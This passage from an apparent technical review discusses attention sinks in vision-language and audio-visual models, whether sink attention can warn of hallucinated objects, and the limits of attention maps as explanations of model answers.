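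Kang and colleagues treated a score of 20 as the threshold for an attention sink, whereas Morini and colleagues set the threshold for their sink filter at the 25th percentile of the scores in each image. As they describe it, the filter removes the three quarters of image tokens with the highest scores, most of which cannot be sinks.

Across ten models, *Look Twice* raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 3.1 to 12.5 points. But it also selects sentences from the retrieved text, and that accounts for most of the gain in the two models where Morini and colleagues tested the parts separately:

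| Model | Unaltered | Image crop only | Text selection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.2 | 23.4 | 30.3 | 31.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.8 | 27.6 | 35.0 | 35.7 |

On two of the benchmarks, the chosen crop beat a same-sized crop from the centre of the image by 0.2 to 1.1 points and a same-sized random crop by 0.3 to 2.0 points. The crop's location therefore seems to matter, but not much, perhaps because the crops cover 46% of the image.

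The visual part did better on tests without retrieved text, where the model received the crop along with the whole image. Five Qwen models gained 1.0 to 4.2 points on average over four benchmarks. On V-star, four of them gained 2.1 to 8.3 points and the largest model lost 1.5. These comparisons support looking again at a relevant region, but they don't isolate the benefit of filtering sinks, because the filter was always on.

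### Attention to sinks as a warning of hallucination

Cleaning a map discards the attention on sinks, which could itself be useful information. Jung and colleagues found that attention to unimodal sinks rises when a model names an object that isn't there. They based their decoding method for audio-visual captions on this rise, which might also serve as a warning. They compared 70 genuine and 70 hallucinated objects, all from the second clause of a caption so that position in the sentence would not explain the difference. Attention to the tokens that show or sound like the object did not differ noticeably between the two groups, so a map of the object alone would have given no warning.

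The method already contains a simple detector. It intervenes only when unimodal sinks receive, on average, at least 1.5 times as much attention as cross-modal sinks, and text tokens receive no more than half of the attention. Jung and colleagues report how the intervention changes captions, but not how many hallucinated and genuine words reach the 1.5 threshold.

Those error rates are needed because most objects in a caption are genuine, unlike in the balanced comparison. The table assumes that the detector catches 80% of hallucinated objects and wrongly flags 20% of genuine ones. Both rates are invented, but the share of hallucinated objects is the actual share in captions by Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

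| Captions | Hallucinated share of objects | Warnings that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced comparison | 50.0% | 80% |
| Animal clips | 37.1% | 70% |
| VGGSound | 20.7% | 51% |
| AudioSet | 10.9% | 33% |

The same detector would be right four times out of five in the balanced comparison and wrong two times out of three on AudioSet.

Checking for a rise in attention to unimodal sinks might also miss many errors. Jung and colleagues link these sinks to disagreement between sound and picture, but of the 175 animal clips whose captions contained a hallucination, they counted only 72 as cases of such disagreement. Attention to unimodal sinks may not rise in the other 103.

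A detector can work even if the attention it uses does not cause the error, and the evidence for causation is mixed. When Jung and colleagues reversed their method to strengthen unimodal sinks, the share of objects that were hallucinated rose from 37.1% to 41.7% on animal clips and from 20.7% to 24.5% on VGGSound, but fell slightly on AudioSet, from 10.9% to 10.6%. The share of animal-clip captions with any hallucination also fell, from 48.2% to 46.8%.

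The full decoding method makes generation 3.7 times slower. A detector could skip the second pass through the model but would still have to identify the sinks. It should also outperform the probability the model assigns to the word, which the model already computes. A fair test would set the threshold on one set of captions and compare the two signals on another. For now, attention to unimodal sinks is a plausible warning sign in audio-visual captioning, but its accuracy as a detector has not been measured.

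### What a clean map leaves open

An attention map can highlight the correct part of an image even when the model's answer is wrong. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied questions for which people had marked the part of the image containing the answer. In several families of vision-language models, the deeper layers on average gave the marked region much more attention per token than the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong. In one example, the model attended to the correct region of a picture of a Logitech product but added a "nano receiver" that the image did not support, probably because "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in text.

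Liu and colleagues describe such models as seeing the evidence without believing it. "Seeing" may be too strong, because an attention weight does not show whether the tokens contain the necessary detail. Liu and colleagues suggest that models rely too heavily on associations from text or fail to use the visual context they have, but they did not test one explanation against the other.

They then used the maps to darken the less-attended parts of each image before asking the question again. To clean a map, they checked whether any patch's value was more than ten times that of every neighbour, and if so, replaced it with the neighbours' average. They attribute such isolated peaks to patches that superficially resemble the evidence, but visual sinks would often look the same. Across four tests of reading text in images, the full method raised the rate of exactly correct answers by 5.7 points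 on average over eight models. In a separate experiment, leaving out the cleaning step lowered the rate from 73.4% to 70.9%.

The largest gain was 11.1 points, in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but the maps for that model came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B because extracting its own attention took too much memory. A map can evidently help a model find an answer even when it doesn't record that model's own processing. The new prompt also told the model to use only words from the picture, especially the highlighted part. That instruction alone could have improved exact matches.

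Attention maps can therefore differ when answers don't, and vice versa. The key edit greatly changed the maps of four models but barely changed their answers, while Liu and colleagues found that models attended to the relevant evidence both when they answered correctly and when they didn't. Removing sinks corrects one known error in a map, but the remaining weights still don't show what each token passes on or how later layers use it.

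Finding out whether the model got the phone number from the shop sign requires an intervention, such as changing the digits on the sign and checking whether the answer changes with them. Blocking attention from the text tokens to the sign's tokens would test only whether the number passes directly from the sign's tokens to the text tokens, since other image tokens could also carry it.
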